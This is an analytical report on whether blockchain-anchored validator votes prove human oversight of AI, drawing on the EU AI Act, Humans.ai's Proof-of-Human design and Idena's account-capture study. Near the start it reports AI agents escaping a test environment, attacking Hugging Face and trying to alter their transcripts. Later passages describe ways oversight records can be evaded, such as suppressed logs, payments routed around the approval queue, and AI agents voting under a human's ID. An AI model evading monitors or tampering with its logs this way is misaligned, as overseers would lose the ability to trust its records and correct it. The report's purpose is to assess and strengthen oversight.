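# Decentralised validators and on-chain records as evidence of human oversight of AI

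## Human oversight, blockchains and the claim to be proved

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person with the necessary competence, information and authority watches the system and can correct or stop it. European law will require it for some systems and buyers want it for others, so firms that run these systems need a way to show they have it. A firm can point to its internal logs and written policy, but it controls both. Several projects offer a different kind of proof. They recruit people over the internet and pay them to approve or reject what an AI system proposes, let holders of a digital token vote on how the system should behave, and record the results on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can quietly alter.

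*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme 2026), a working paper on audit evidence, gives a reason to keep records outside an AI system's environment. It starts from a 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not rest only on records kept in an environment those agents can influence.

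However, a validator network mostly produces approvals. An approval records that a person agreed to one action proposed by an AI system, and it may or may not reflect a real review. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri thinks that six months later many organisations could show that the override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether there was still time to intervene. The distinction between oversight and approval is sound, although Phiri gives no figures and has a trademarked framework for such records to promote.

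### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out in some detail what an overseer must be able to do, so it is a useful standard even for systems it does not cover. Its oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are those with a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and those in regulated products under Annex I. The Act splits the duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

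Article 14 is the centre of it. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must also supply it in such a way that the overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
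- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A validator's vote on a proposed action corresponds to one item on this list, the power to disregard an output. Three others concern what the overseer knows. The last concerns the whole system, which a vote against one action does not halt.

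Deployers of remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, must also not act on an identification unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This two-person check is the closest the three articles come to a panel of validators, but the people doing it must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

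Under Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The article leaves them free to organise their own resources, so it does not obviously rule out hiring outsiders as overseers, but deployers remain responsible for choosing competent ones.

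*Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of the three articles mentions a blockchain, a token or a vote. Article 12 also does not require that later changes to a log be detectable, so a blockchain record would exceed its requirements on that one point.

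The Act is much vaguer about what makes oversight effective. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, noted that the draft called for competent overseers without saying which qualifications they need, but accepted that a law covering every sector could perhaps do no better before standards existed. The final wording is just as general. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still an open challenge to set clear standards for "effective" oversight and for when an overseer understands a system well enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements themselves to later guidance.

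Under those drafts, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a vendor cannot claim that adding validators takes a system out of that class. EU data protection law had left more room for such a claim, because its rule on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by machine. Laux recounts the resulting criticism that a person who merely rubber-stamps the output might be enough to escape the rule.

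### When the duties apply

Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The institute's copies of Articles 12 and 26 now show both new dates.

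Papers, compliance plans and sales decks that still give August 2026 for the high-risk duties are therefore out of date, though some were right at the time. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, published an article advising deployers to plan for August 2026 unless the law was formally amended, as it later was. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the transparency rules among the parts of the Act that did start to apply that month.

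When a high-risk system is already on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor who says in 2026 that a product "meets Article 14" is describing a duty that does not yet apply and may not apply to that product for years.

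### An AI agent that pays invoices

All the checks use the same example. A firm has an AI agent that reads invoices and proposes 10,000 payments a month. Of these, 100 are wrong because they duplicate another payment, inflate the amount or name a fraudster's bank account instead of the supplier's. Each proposal goes to five paid validators, and the money is released once three approve. The firm anchors the approvals on a public blockchain and tells its auditor that humans oversee the AI.

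An agent of this kind probably falls outside Annex III, so the Act serves here as a standard for comparison rather than a legal duty. Reviewing the agent's proposals would still take a lot of work. Five votes on each proposal make 50,000 votes a month. At two minutes each, they take about 1,670 hours, the full-time work of ten or eleven people. A validator who approves everything without looking will be right 99 times in 100.

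Suppose a file records one of these approvals, with the payee, the account number, the amount and the validator's vote. A hash is a short string of fixed length, computed from the file with a public formula. Changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different string. The firm can publish the hash and keep the file private. To add a digital signature, software signs the hash with the validator's secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature establishes that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not who that was or whether they had read the invoice.

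A blockchain is a ledger with copies held by many computers. It stores entries in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, and the other computers can detect it. Anchoring means writing a file's hash to an outside ledger, such as a blockchain, to show that the file existed by a certain time and has not changed since. Brömme notes that anchoring does not by itself establish who wrote the file, whether they had authority to, or whether the contents are true.

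Tokens are units that the ledger credits to an account and that the holder can usually sell. Many projects pay their validators in tokens. Some also require validators to deposit tokens as security, which is called a stake. Losing some or all of the stake as a penalty is called slashing. Tokens can also carry votes, with each participant's vote weighted by how many tokens they hold or have staked. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by vote and uses software on a blockchain to carry them out. A new account on such a ledger typically costs almost nothing, so one party can open a large number and pose as many different participants, which is called a Sybil attack. In the example, anyone who holds three of the five accounts assigned to a payment can release it alone.

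"Validator" has two meanings, and confusing them can make a product look better than it is. In most writing on blockchains, a validator is a computer that checks transactions and adds blocks to the chain. "Server validator" is a clearer name for it. It settles questions with a definite answer, such as whether a signature is valid or an account holds enough funds. A human validator is a person paid to approve or reject an AI system's requests or outputs, who has to make judgments such as whether an invoice is genuine. A vendor who advertises thousands of validators may be counting servers, which don't make these judgments.

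### Six claims in one sentence

"Humans oversee this AI" combines six claims. The table lists each with the closest wording in the Act and explains what it means for the payments.

| Claim | Nearest wording in the AI Act | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| The validators are separate people | Two people verify separately (Article 14(5), biometric identification only) | Five votes come from five people |
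| They are qualified and accountable | Competence, training, authority, support (Article 26(2)) | Each can judge an invoice, and the firm can hold each of them to account |
| They review | Monitor the system's operation (Article 14(4)(a)) | Each examines the invoice before voting |
| They understand what they approve | Know the system's limits, notice automation bias, interpret output (Article 14(4)(a) to (c)) | Each can see that the bank account is not the supplier's usual one, and knows why that matters |
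| They can stop or change the system | Override, reverse, halt (Article 14(4)(d) and (e)); suspend use (Article 26(5)) | Someone can block a payment and can also switch off the agent |
| The record is complete, authentic and matches what was done | Automatic logs (Article 12), kept for at least six months (Article 26(6)) | The log covers all 10,000 payments and agrees with the bank's statement |

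Some of the claims match the three articles loosely. The articles require more than one overseer only for biometric identification, so the first claim does not correspond to a general requirement. The claim still matters here because validator networks offer the number of reviewers as the safeguard.

Each claim is about a different fact, so even excellent evidence for one doesn't prove the next. Suppose the firm proves that the five accounts belong to five living people. Perhaps none of them has ever handled an invoice, so the firm replaces them with five accountants under contract, whose names and certificates it has checked. The certificates are evidence only of competence. The accountants earn a fee per vote, and their click is the same whether or not they open the file. Laux treats lack of competence and bad incentives as separate problems for this sort of reason.

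Software could log that each accountant had the invoice open for three minutes. That is some evidence of review. But if the screen leaves out the fact that the supplier's bank details changed the day before, three careful minutes will not uncover the fraud, and an accountant may in any case lean on the agent's own note that everything matches. (Laux cites a survey that found people mostly unable to perform the oversight that policies assign to them, while adding that the evidence on such biases is still in dispute.)

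An accountant who does spot the fraud has one vote in five, so the money still leaves if three colleagues approve. Whether anyone can halt the agent depends on who holds its passwords and its access to the bank, not on whether the accountant spots the fraud. It can also be hard to establish later whether anyone could have stopped the payment. Royce Priem, in a reply to Phiri's post, points out that the chance to intervene exists only at the moment of decision, and that if it wasn't recorded then, later paperwork can't recover it.

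A working stop button, in turn, is not evidence that the log is complete or accurate. The agent may have a second route to the bank that bypasses the queue, or three validators may approve a payment to one account and the agent may send it to another. Brömme lists this mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the threats to such records. He also warns that a compromised logging system could suppress an event at capture, the step before hashing where it is first recorded, and anchor a harmless substitute.

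Some evidence supports two claims at once. If the firm slips known bad payments into the queue and the validators reject nearly all of them, somebody must have looked at them and understood enough to tell good from bad. The reviewer could still have been one person with five accounts, or another AI system.

A blockchain improves the record most directly, but the record supports the fewest conclusions about the other parts. At its best, the record would show 10,000 payments, each with at least three valid signatures, a hash on the chain and an amount that matches the bank's. One person with five keys and a script that approves everything would leave an equally clean record that included all 100 wrong payments.

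## How validator networks are meant to supervise an AI

Designers of validator networks want outsiders, rather than the firm that runs an AI system, to decide what the system may do. The firm usually wants the system's requests approved, so it is a poor judge of them.

Humans.ai, a company founded in 2020 to sell AI-generated voices and video, developed this idea in detail in its *White Paper 1.0* (2021) and called it Proof-of-Human. The company complained that almost nobody was accountable for misuse of AI, such as deepfakes and biased recruiting software. It proposed human validators who would "act as an independent party", and a permanent record of who had contributed to each piece of AI output and who was responsible for it. A later company article, *technology is changing the way organizations develop and implement AI applications*, says the validators' biometric data would prove that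 an AI "is still under close biological supervision".

The proposal is most convincing in the company's first market, licensed copies of people's voices. A woman who licenses her voice cannot listen to every use of it, and the platform has a reason to be lenient because it earns money from each one. A contract with the platform would mostly help her after the harm was done. Independent validators who stand to lose a deposit could check every script against her conditions before any audio exists, and she could look up afterwards what they had approved.

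### From the owner's rules to the final vote

Under Proof-of-Human, the owner of an AI model sets the rules for its use. *The Proof of Human technology*, an undated post on the Humans.ai blog, gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who puts a model of her voice on the platform and forbids obscene content and hate speech. She can change these rules at any time. She also sets the price of a request, the stake that validators need and how many of them must agree.

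HEART, the platform's general token, is used to pay for requests and serves as the stake. Each model also has its own token, which *White Paper 1.0* calls GENE1. Its holders can vote on the model's rules if the owner opens those rules to a DAO. Otherwise, the community only advises and Alice decides.

Suppose an advertiser wants Alice's voice to read a script of twelve sentences. The request would go through these steps:

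1. The advertiser's app sends the script, along with the HEART tokens that Alice's settings require.
2. Software checks the payment. If it is too small, the request goes no further.
3. Software cuts the script into subtasks, such as single sentences, and decides which of them need validation.
4. Several human validators, whom the company calls "agents", receive each of those subtasks and vote yes or no on whether it complies with Alice's rules. They must have staked a minimum amount of HEART.
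5. Another group of human validators, the "block producers", receives the subtasks together with the agents' combined votes. They have staked both HEART and GENE1, and they vote on whether to accept the whole request and sign it onto the blockchain.
6. If they accept, the model produces the audio. Alice, the validators and the people whose computers ran the model share the payment.

With five agents per sentence, the advertisement's script would collect 60 votes before the final one. But the third step lets software select which subtasks a person sees, and the company does not explain how it would select them. The company describes the validation contract even more loosely, saying that automatic checks screen the request and human validators add a further check "if the contract specifies it". An approved request may therefore contain parts that nobody read, and an auditor would want to know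 what share of the subtasks went to a person.

Splitting the text also removes context. "Hi Mum, it's me" and "I've lost my phone" are harmless sentences, and an agent who sees only "Please send the money to this account" might approve that too. Together they form a common fraud, which a cloned voice makes more convincing. The block producers see the whole request and could catch this, so the system relies on the final vote more than one would expect given the 60 votes before it.

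A block producer's weight in that vote depends on the HEART and GENE1 they have staked and, if the owner wants, on other factors such as reputation. The company planned to use a modified version of Tendermint, a method for servers to agree on the next block that normally requires more than two thirds of the voting weight. If five block producers held 70, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the weight, the largest could approve any request alone, so a record with five signatures would reflect one person's decision.

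The initial distribution of HEART was also uneven. The company allotted 20 per cent of the supply to a private sale, 10 per cent to its own team and 1 per cent to the public sale. These figures raise the question of who would hold the most weight over any particular model, but they are not enough to answer it.

Validators who disrupt the approval process would lose some or all of their stake. The blog post adds that those who consistently approve requests against the owner's rules would lose their position. But someone must first notice that an approved request broke a rule, and the validators are the ones supposed to judge that. For disputes that software cannot settle, the company intended to use an outside arbitration system such as Aragon. New validators would earn the minimum stake by completing a game-like training course in the app, so they may not have their own money at risk at first.

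A validator would sign a vote with a phone or smartwatch that combines a secret key with a biometric reading, such as a fingerprint, a heartbeat or a scan of the face or retina. If this works, it adds evidence that a living person was present at the signing, but not that they had read the script.

### What the validators check, and when

Human validators in this design examine the request before the AI runs. According to *White Paper 1.0*, a validator signs the input, software verifies the signature, and the model runs. The user who made the request then verifies the output, without the validators' involvement.

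Voting before the model runs makes sense for Alice's voice. The script determines the words in the audio, so validators who have read it know most of what the model will produce, although not the tone or the pictures the advertiser will add. With an agent that pays invoices, all five validators would be right to approve the request "Pay the invoices that arrived this week", but the 100 wrong payments appear only after the agent has read the invoices, so validators who have already voted never see them.

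The firm can fix this by making each proposed payment a separate request, so that the validators vote on it before it reaches the bank. The network in the invoice example works this way. Humans.ai's design could probably do the same, since apps on the platform can feed one model's output into another, and validators who check the second model's input are also checking the first model's output. But the developer has to build the system that way. A buyer should find out where in the process the vote takes place, because "a human approves every request" is true of both arrangements.

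Validators check each request against the owner's rules, so their approval shows only that the request complies with those rules. If a firm's rules require only an invoice number and an amount below €10,000, a conscientious validator will approve a €4,000 payment that has an invoice number, even if the money is going to a fraudster's account.

According to Humans.ai's *White Paper 1.0*, a validator's vote certifies both that the request complies with the rules and that the AI has human oversight. The validator can judge compliance, but a vote on the input does not show that the validator has the wider abilities that Article 14 lists.

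The owner can change the approval rules, the minimum stake and the validators' financial incentives, which raises a further problem when a firm uses the design as evidence. These powers are reasonable for Alice, since she is the one whom misuse of her voice would hurt. In the invoice example, however, the owner is the firm under audit. It could loosen a rule that produces too many rejections, and the record would still show full compliance. So the auditor needs a record of rule changes as well as votes.

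An owner may also choose the validators. Humans.ai planned this option, which it calls Proof-of-Authority, for specialised fields and for owners who want to keep full control of their models. Its example is a medical model whose owner picks validators with a medical degree. This checks competence far more directly than requiring a deposit of tokens, which anyone with enough tokens can make. However, validators chosen this way are less independent of the owner. Humans.ai expected that in most cases they would represent the owner or a body the owner had appointed.

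A service would periodically combine many entries into one hash, called a Merkle root, and publish that on the public chain instead of every decision. Changes made to the entries before publication would go undetected. The company said it still had to work out technical details of this step.

Humans.ai acknowledged that validators may interpret the same rule differently and that a strict voting requirement, such as unanimity, can delay a request. Delay is a more serious problem for 10,000 payments a month than for an advertisement, giving a firm that makes those payments a reason to ask for fewer or quicker votes.

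### What Humans.ai built

Everything above comes from a plan and the company's descriptions of it. The white paper opens with a legal notice that the company could change the technology at its discretion. At the time, the company had a test version of its synthetic media studio and a live service, Tovid.ai, that turned text into video for business customers. It also reported launching a biometrics product in June 2021. The app for human validators was due in the third quarter of 2022 and the main blockchain in the fourth.

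The blockchain went live on 29 May 2023. The company's page *Humans Blockchain* describes it as fully operational but "in mainnet-alpha stage", with 50 validators. These are server validators, and the page tells newcomers to set up a computer system and stake HEART. *The Testnet is Live*, a post about the earlier test network, says validators record and verify transactions, and lists companies such as Moonstake among them. Yet the heading of *Humans Blockchain* credits the validators with anchoring "the integrity of AI".

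Evidence that Proof-of-Human itself went into use is much harder to find. A company post, *Roadmap reveals the path to the decentralised AI Ecosystem*, gave it a new launch date of November 2023. *Blockchain Live Features*, an undated post from after the blockchain's launch, covers staking, votes on changes to the blockchain and transfers to other chains, but not Proof-of-Human. The technical documentation's *List of Modules* has no component for it either. The list does include a slashing component, but this is part of the standard software for server validators, alongside a component that handles evidence of offences such as signing two conflicting blocks.

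The company may still have built Proof-of-Human despite these omissions. The post may predate November 2023, and developers could have written Proof-of-Human as a separate layer, as the white paper proposed, without adding a component to the main chain. But none of these documents gives the number of human validators, or of requests they voted on or rejected. An undated version of the company's home page, *Create your unbiased AI*, uses the present tense to claim that the mechanism "ensures" governance and verification, but that is marketing copy. An auditor should treat Proof-of-Human as a plan until the company produces figures for its validators and their votes.

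The company has since moved towards letting AI systems check each other. Its paper *$HEART* (March 2026) describes a test blockchain on which AI agents write changes to the blockchain's own code, test them and vote on them. People also vote, and a decision needs agreement from both groups, so humans would keep a veto. The paper does not mention Proof-of-Human. It reports that the company had created 33 agents, which had produced three code changes that passed their tests.

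The accompanying web page, *The Blockchain of AIs*, gives people a smaller role. Two other AI agents score each piece of work from 1 to 10, and the network accepts it if the average is at least 6. The page says that "the chain decides what matters", not a human operator, and it plans for AI agents to propose, vote on and carry out changes from 2027 onwards.

The figures on that page also show why such claims need checking. The page gives the number of blocks as 847, while the March paper gives more than 32,000. It also shows two different results for round 847, an average of 8.75 from one pair of agents and 8.5 from another. The page may be out of date and the displays may be only illustrations, but in any case they are not records of what happened on a blockchain.

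Humans.ai now sells AI agents, which it calls "AI Humans", for jobs such as customer service. According to its product page, *AI Humans that work. For real*, other AI agents verify every output, the customer approves an agent before it goes into service, difficult cases can go to a person, and a blockchain records every decision. The company names the telecoms operator Omantel and public bodies in India and Romania as customers. These are the company's own claims, and the page gives the number of countries as four in one place and three in another.

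A person who handles the difficult cases might exercise real oversight, but only over the cases that reach them. If the invoice agent and the agents checking it all miss a changed bank account, they won't pass the payment to that person, even though it would still be correct to say that every output is verified.

### Risk tiers, human inputs and registries

ETHOS, a proposal Chaffer and colleagues published in December 2024, sorts AI agents into tiers by risk and gives riskier agents more oversight. It combines a DAO and staked validators with non-transferable compliance tokens, so the operator of a failing agent cannot buy a better agent's token.

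Sorting by risk reduces the work of reviewing everything. If the firm applied the same idea to individual payments, it might send validators only those with new bank details. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 payments have new details. With five votes on each, validators would cast 2,000 votes instead of 50,000. That is about 67 hours of work at two minutes per vote, so the firm could afford more careful reviewers. But the duplicate and inflated payments to familiar accounts would pass without review. The person or software that assigns the tiers therefore makes an important oversight decision before any validator votes.

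A compliance token applies to the agent as a whole, so it cannot show that a particular payment was correct. It can also become misleading if the developer replaces the underlying model and nobody repeats the assessment.

In 2022, Dehouche and Blythman proposed a protocol for collecting human inputs through Ethereum, a widely used public blockchain. Collecting people's answers is useful for many purposes, including training an AI, but it amounts to control only if the AI has to wait for the answer and act on it. In the invoice example, a validator's "no" must stop the payment, not just serve as advice the agent can ignore.

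ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for AI agents, provides shared registries where such judgments could be recorded and found. According to Humans.ai's *$HEART*, the standard has one registry for the agents themselves, one for their reputation and one for validation. *$HEART* also reports that more than 24,000 agents had registered by March 2026, but this figure does not show how many had been validated.

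Ethereum identifies participants by address, and an address can belong to a person, a company or a program. A validation recorded from an address is therefore not proof of human review.

The table compares the four arrangements Humans.ai has described. "Claims addressed" means the design includes a feature aimed at the claim, whether or not that feature works.

| Design | What the human sees | When | Who pays | What the blockchain records | Claims addressed |
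|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Human with open validators (planned) | Agents see parts of a request, block producers the whole | Before the AI runs | The app that makes the request | Requests and decisions | Separate people, through biometrics; accountability, through stakes; review, through votes; power to stop a single request; record |
| Proof-of-Human with owner-chosen validators (planned) | The request | Before the AI runs | The app that makes the request | A periodic hash of many entries | Qualification, if the owner selects for it; review; power to stop a single request; record |
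| Test blockchain run by AI agents (2026) | Proposed changes to the blockchain | After an AI agent has drafted them | People pay for the computing their agents use | Proposals, research and code changes | Power to change the system, shared with AI agents; record |
| "AI Humans" (on sale) | Candidate agents, then the cases passed on to a person | Before deployment, then as cases arise | The customer | Every decision, action and output, according to the company | Power to refuse deployment; review of some cases; record |

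## Checking that each validator is a separate living person

Five approvals are worth more than one only if they come from different people. Suppose a careful reviewer misses one wrong payment in five. If five such people review each payment independently and three must approve, about 6 of the month's 100 wrong payments get through. If one such reviewer votes from all five accounts, 20 get through, and if a fraudster holds the accounts, all 100 can. In all three cases, the record shows the required approvals for every payment that got through.

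A firm can identify the reviewers it employs from its payroll, but a network that recruits strangers needs another method. Several projects offer proof of personhood, which is meant to show that each account belongs to a different living person. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2023) describes the goal as a list of public keys to which each human can add one key and a bot can add none, ideally without revealing anyone's identity. He argues that without such a list, wealthy participants can capture online votes much more easily, and that government-backed identity may sacrifice too much privacy. Anonymity could also protect validators, since fraudsters cannot easily threaten people they cannot identify.

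### What each method checks

World ID is the best-known biometric scheme. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project behind it, World (formerly Worldcoin). To enrol, a person installs an app, which generates a secret key and a public key, and then visits an Orb, a device that photographs the iris. The Orb checks that this is a real, living person and that the iris does not match anyone already enrolled. If both checks succeed, it signs a message approving a hash of the scan. Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so this hash, unlike the kind used for anchoring, must be similar for similar scans. According to Biometric Update, World splits the resulting code into pieces across a distributed database and queries it to check whether the code is already there.

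The app can later prove to a website that its user has a key on the list without revealing which key. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while keeping the underlying data secret.

Finding duplicates is much harder than unlocking a phone, which only compares a face with one stored face. Humanity's *Whitepaper*, from a project that enrols people by their palms, explains that a uniqueness check must compare each newcomer with everyone on the list. A false match turns away an honest applicant, and missing a real match lets one person in twice. The *Whitepaper* cites a 2006 Fujitsu study of palm veins in which fewer than 0.00008 per cent of comparisons produced a false match. At exactly that rate, a newcomer would have a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrongly matched on a list of 10,000 people, and about a 55 per cent chance on a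 list of a million. A network with a few thousand validators therefore has a far easier job than World, which counts nearly 18 million verified people, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026).

The enrolment device must also be trustworthy. Buterin warns that a single malicious or hacked Orb manufacturer could create unlimited fake identities. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists compromised Orbs and the covert acquisition of World IDs among the security risks.

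*Humanode Whitepaper* (2021) describes Humanode, a blockchain on which people authorise servers with an encrypted face scan and a liveness check, which is meant to tell a living face from a photo or mask. Each person's server has equal weight. The servers do the validating, so the people behind them need never see an AI system's proposals.

Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, has everyone solve puzzles at the same time, because one person cannot solve them for many accounts at once. Participants have two minutes to solve six "flips". Each flip is a set of pictures that tell a story in one order and make no sense in another.

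In vouching schemes, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person. BrightID does this in group video calls. Proof of Humanity requires a voucher, a public video and a deposit, which the newcomer loses if a challenger shows that the video is not genuine. These schemes need little equipment, but Buterin notes that they are hard to join without knowing a member and can easily stay within one community. This is a drawback for a review panel, whose members should not be friends with each other.

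Document checks compare a passport or identity card with the applicant's face and look for the same document elsewhere on the list. Someone with two passports may be able to enrol twice unless the checker also compares names, birth dates or faces. Forgery is a growing problem in online checks. NIST, the US standards institute, has added controls against deepfakes and injection attacks to its identity guidelines. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's footage with false footage.

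| Method | What the check covers | How often | What a holder can still sell or lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | A living person whose iris is not yet on the list | In person at enrolment; later proofs rely on a key | The account, or its use for a single task |
| Humanode | A living person whose face is not yet on the list | At enrolment; a buyer should ask how often it recurs | Control of the authorised server |
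| Idena | Someone who can solve the puzzles while everyone else does | Every one to three weeks | The key, plus a few minutes of puzzle-solving per session |
| Vouching | A person whom existing members accept as real | Usually on joining | The account, and vouches for other people |
| Government documents | A genuine document that matches the applicant | At enrolment, unless the firm repeats it | The login, or a session that is already open |

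None of these checks happen when a validator votes on a payment. The older Worldcoin white paper, in a copy kept by WorldDAO, lists deduplication and authentication as separate requirements. Deduplication stops a person from enrolling twice. Authentication has to show that the person using the account is the one who enrolled, which for a validator requires a check at each vote.

### World ID for people and for their AI agents

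A World ID used to be tied to the device its holder enrolled with. Version 4.0, which World presented on 17 April 2026, replaced this with an account that works on several devices and lets its holder change keys and recover access, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

Recovery may discourage outright sales, because a buyer cannot be sure that the seller won't take the account back. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) cites reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites were offering World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and gives an alleged price of $30. But recovery does little to stop someone renting out an account for an afternoon, and being able to use several devices at once might make renting easier, since the owner can keep their own phone.

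The new version also uses single-use nullifiers. A nullifier is a code that lets a service detect when the same ID is used again without learning whose it is. Making each one single-use stops websites from comparing codes to track a person. A validator network still has to detect when one ID holds two seats. An assessor can test this by asking one enrolled person to try to take two seats on the same panel.

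In March 2026 World also launched AgentKit, a toolkit with which a verified person can delegate their identity to an AI agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). The person has to do very little. According to setup instructions from Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI agents, one transaction on World's blockchain links a digital wallet to the verified person, and the agent then signs its own messages with that wallet. Unchained reported that World first released the toolkit to developers and later opened it to individuals.

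This is useful for a shop that wants to know whether a thousand agents represent a thousand customers or one. In a validator network, however, a person could register an agent and let it vote on every payment. The proof that a unique human stood behind each vote would be genuine, even though no human had voted. World's designers want people to share an ID only by explicit delegation, according to a summary of a World ID presentation by Dock, an identity company. A network could use that to refuse delegated proofs, so a buyer should find out whether the network can tell them apart from a person's own proofs and which kinds it accepts.

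### How Idena verified people and lost control of the accounts

Idena provides the best evidence of what happens after a network succeeds in verifying people. Ohlhaver and colleagues followed it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Two of those colleagues, Nikulin and Berman, held Idena's token, and Nikulin is also a founder of Idena. Ohlhaver held no tokens and received no payment for the paper. The results reflect badly on Idena's original design, which makes it less likely that the two tokenholders biased them in Idena's favour, although Idena had abandoned that design by the time the paper was published.

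Idena made accounts hard to fake and hard to sell. The study found no successful use of bots to create fake accounts during the period. Few people could solve the puzzles for more than one account in two minutes, and the authors estimate the maximum at two or three, though only from anecdotes. To discourage sales, Idena locked 20 per cent of each account's earnings. Anyone with the secret key could withdraw that money by closing the account, so a buyer risked losing both to the seller, who still knew the key.

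Operators found it cheaper to recruit people to solve the puzzles while keeping control of their keys. In December 2020, one Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who did the sessions for pay or found others to do them. Some operators gave participants altered software that hid the keys from them. This is called puppeteering, where one party controls the accounts of real, verified people, usually by paying them.

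Their evidence for the first phase, up to March 2021, is mostly messages like this one and repeated one-way transfers from many accounts to the same address. They did not systematically analyse transfers from those months. In March 2021 Idena introduced delegation, which let accounts join a visible group, called a pool, and share one server. An operator could now serve members without holding their keys, so signs that the operator held them anyway became more telling.

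The authors examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that joined or left a pool at the same time or one after another, as if a single program controlled them. They also traced the money and found that in most pools the operator kept the members' rewards, received what members had earned before joining, and got the locked savings when an account closed. All 31 pools showed signs that the operator had the keys, with minor exceptions in two. The authors then counted pools that sent each other money as one entity, which left 23 entities.

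In May 2022 those 23 entities made up less than 0.6 per cent of the distinct entities on the network, but they controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts and the distribution of about 48 per cent of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 per cent of the accounts and 24 per cent of the rewards. The network had peaked at 15,778 accounts a month earlier. Independent accounts fell from 62 per cent of the network in June 2021 to 27 per cent in May 2022.

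Small sums were enough to cause this. As the crisis approached, Idena rewarded an account with roughly $2 to $14 per session, for work that the study describes as taking 15 minutes in one place and 30 in another. Operators paid participants separately, in private and in local currency, so the study had to assume that they paid market rates. It puts the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, two places where operators confirmed paying people. At those rates, an operator who paid a Russian participant $1.09 for half an hour would profit even from a $2 reward. Validators who earn a fee for every vote could be worth more to an operator than Idena's participants were.

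Shared keys are not conclusive evidence of puppeteering, because identical transfers could also come from willing members who had hired someone to manage their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely for the large pools, because they found no advertising for such services, no lawsuits and no complaints from members, and because operators with about 14 per cent of the accounts admitted paying people to do the sessions. The lack of lawsuits and complaints is weak evidence, though, since members may not have known that they had an account. For an auditor, members' consent hardly matters, because a firm does not have 500 reviewers if one operator casts 500 people's votes.

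The 40 per cent figure could be too low, because it leaves out 84 pools with between 15 and 100 accounts, which held another 21.5 per cent of the network and had similarly low balances. It also leaves out any operator who never declared a pool. The figure could also be too high, because two pools that exchange money may have different owners.

Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that keeping out bots, which they call *de jure* Sybil resistance, is not enough. *De facto* Sybil resistance also requires keeping out people who act on someone else's orders as a bot would. Idena achieved only the first. Its puzzles could establish that a human was present, but not who would control the account afterwards or whether the human was an adult. One Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

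Even the success against bots may be out of date. The study's evidence that flips defeated AI ends in May 2022, and its authors expected that advanced models might eventually solve them. In August 2022 Idena began adding noise to the pictures to hinder image recognition. AI has improved greatly since then, so a vendor who relies on such puzzles in 2026 should provide results from a test against current models, with the same two-minute limit and the pictures as participants see them.

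### The chance of capturing a panel

Idena's participants were not reviewing an AI system, but its figures give an idea of what a similar concentration would do to the invoice panel. Suppose the network draws five seats at random from a large pool of accounts, and a bloc controls a share *p* of them. The bloc can release a payment alone if it holds three, four or five seats:

P = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

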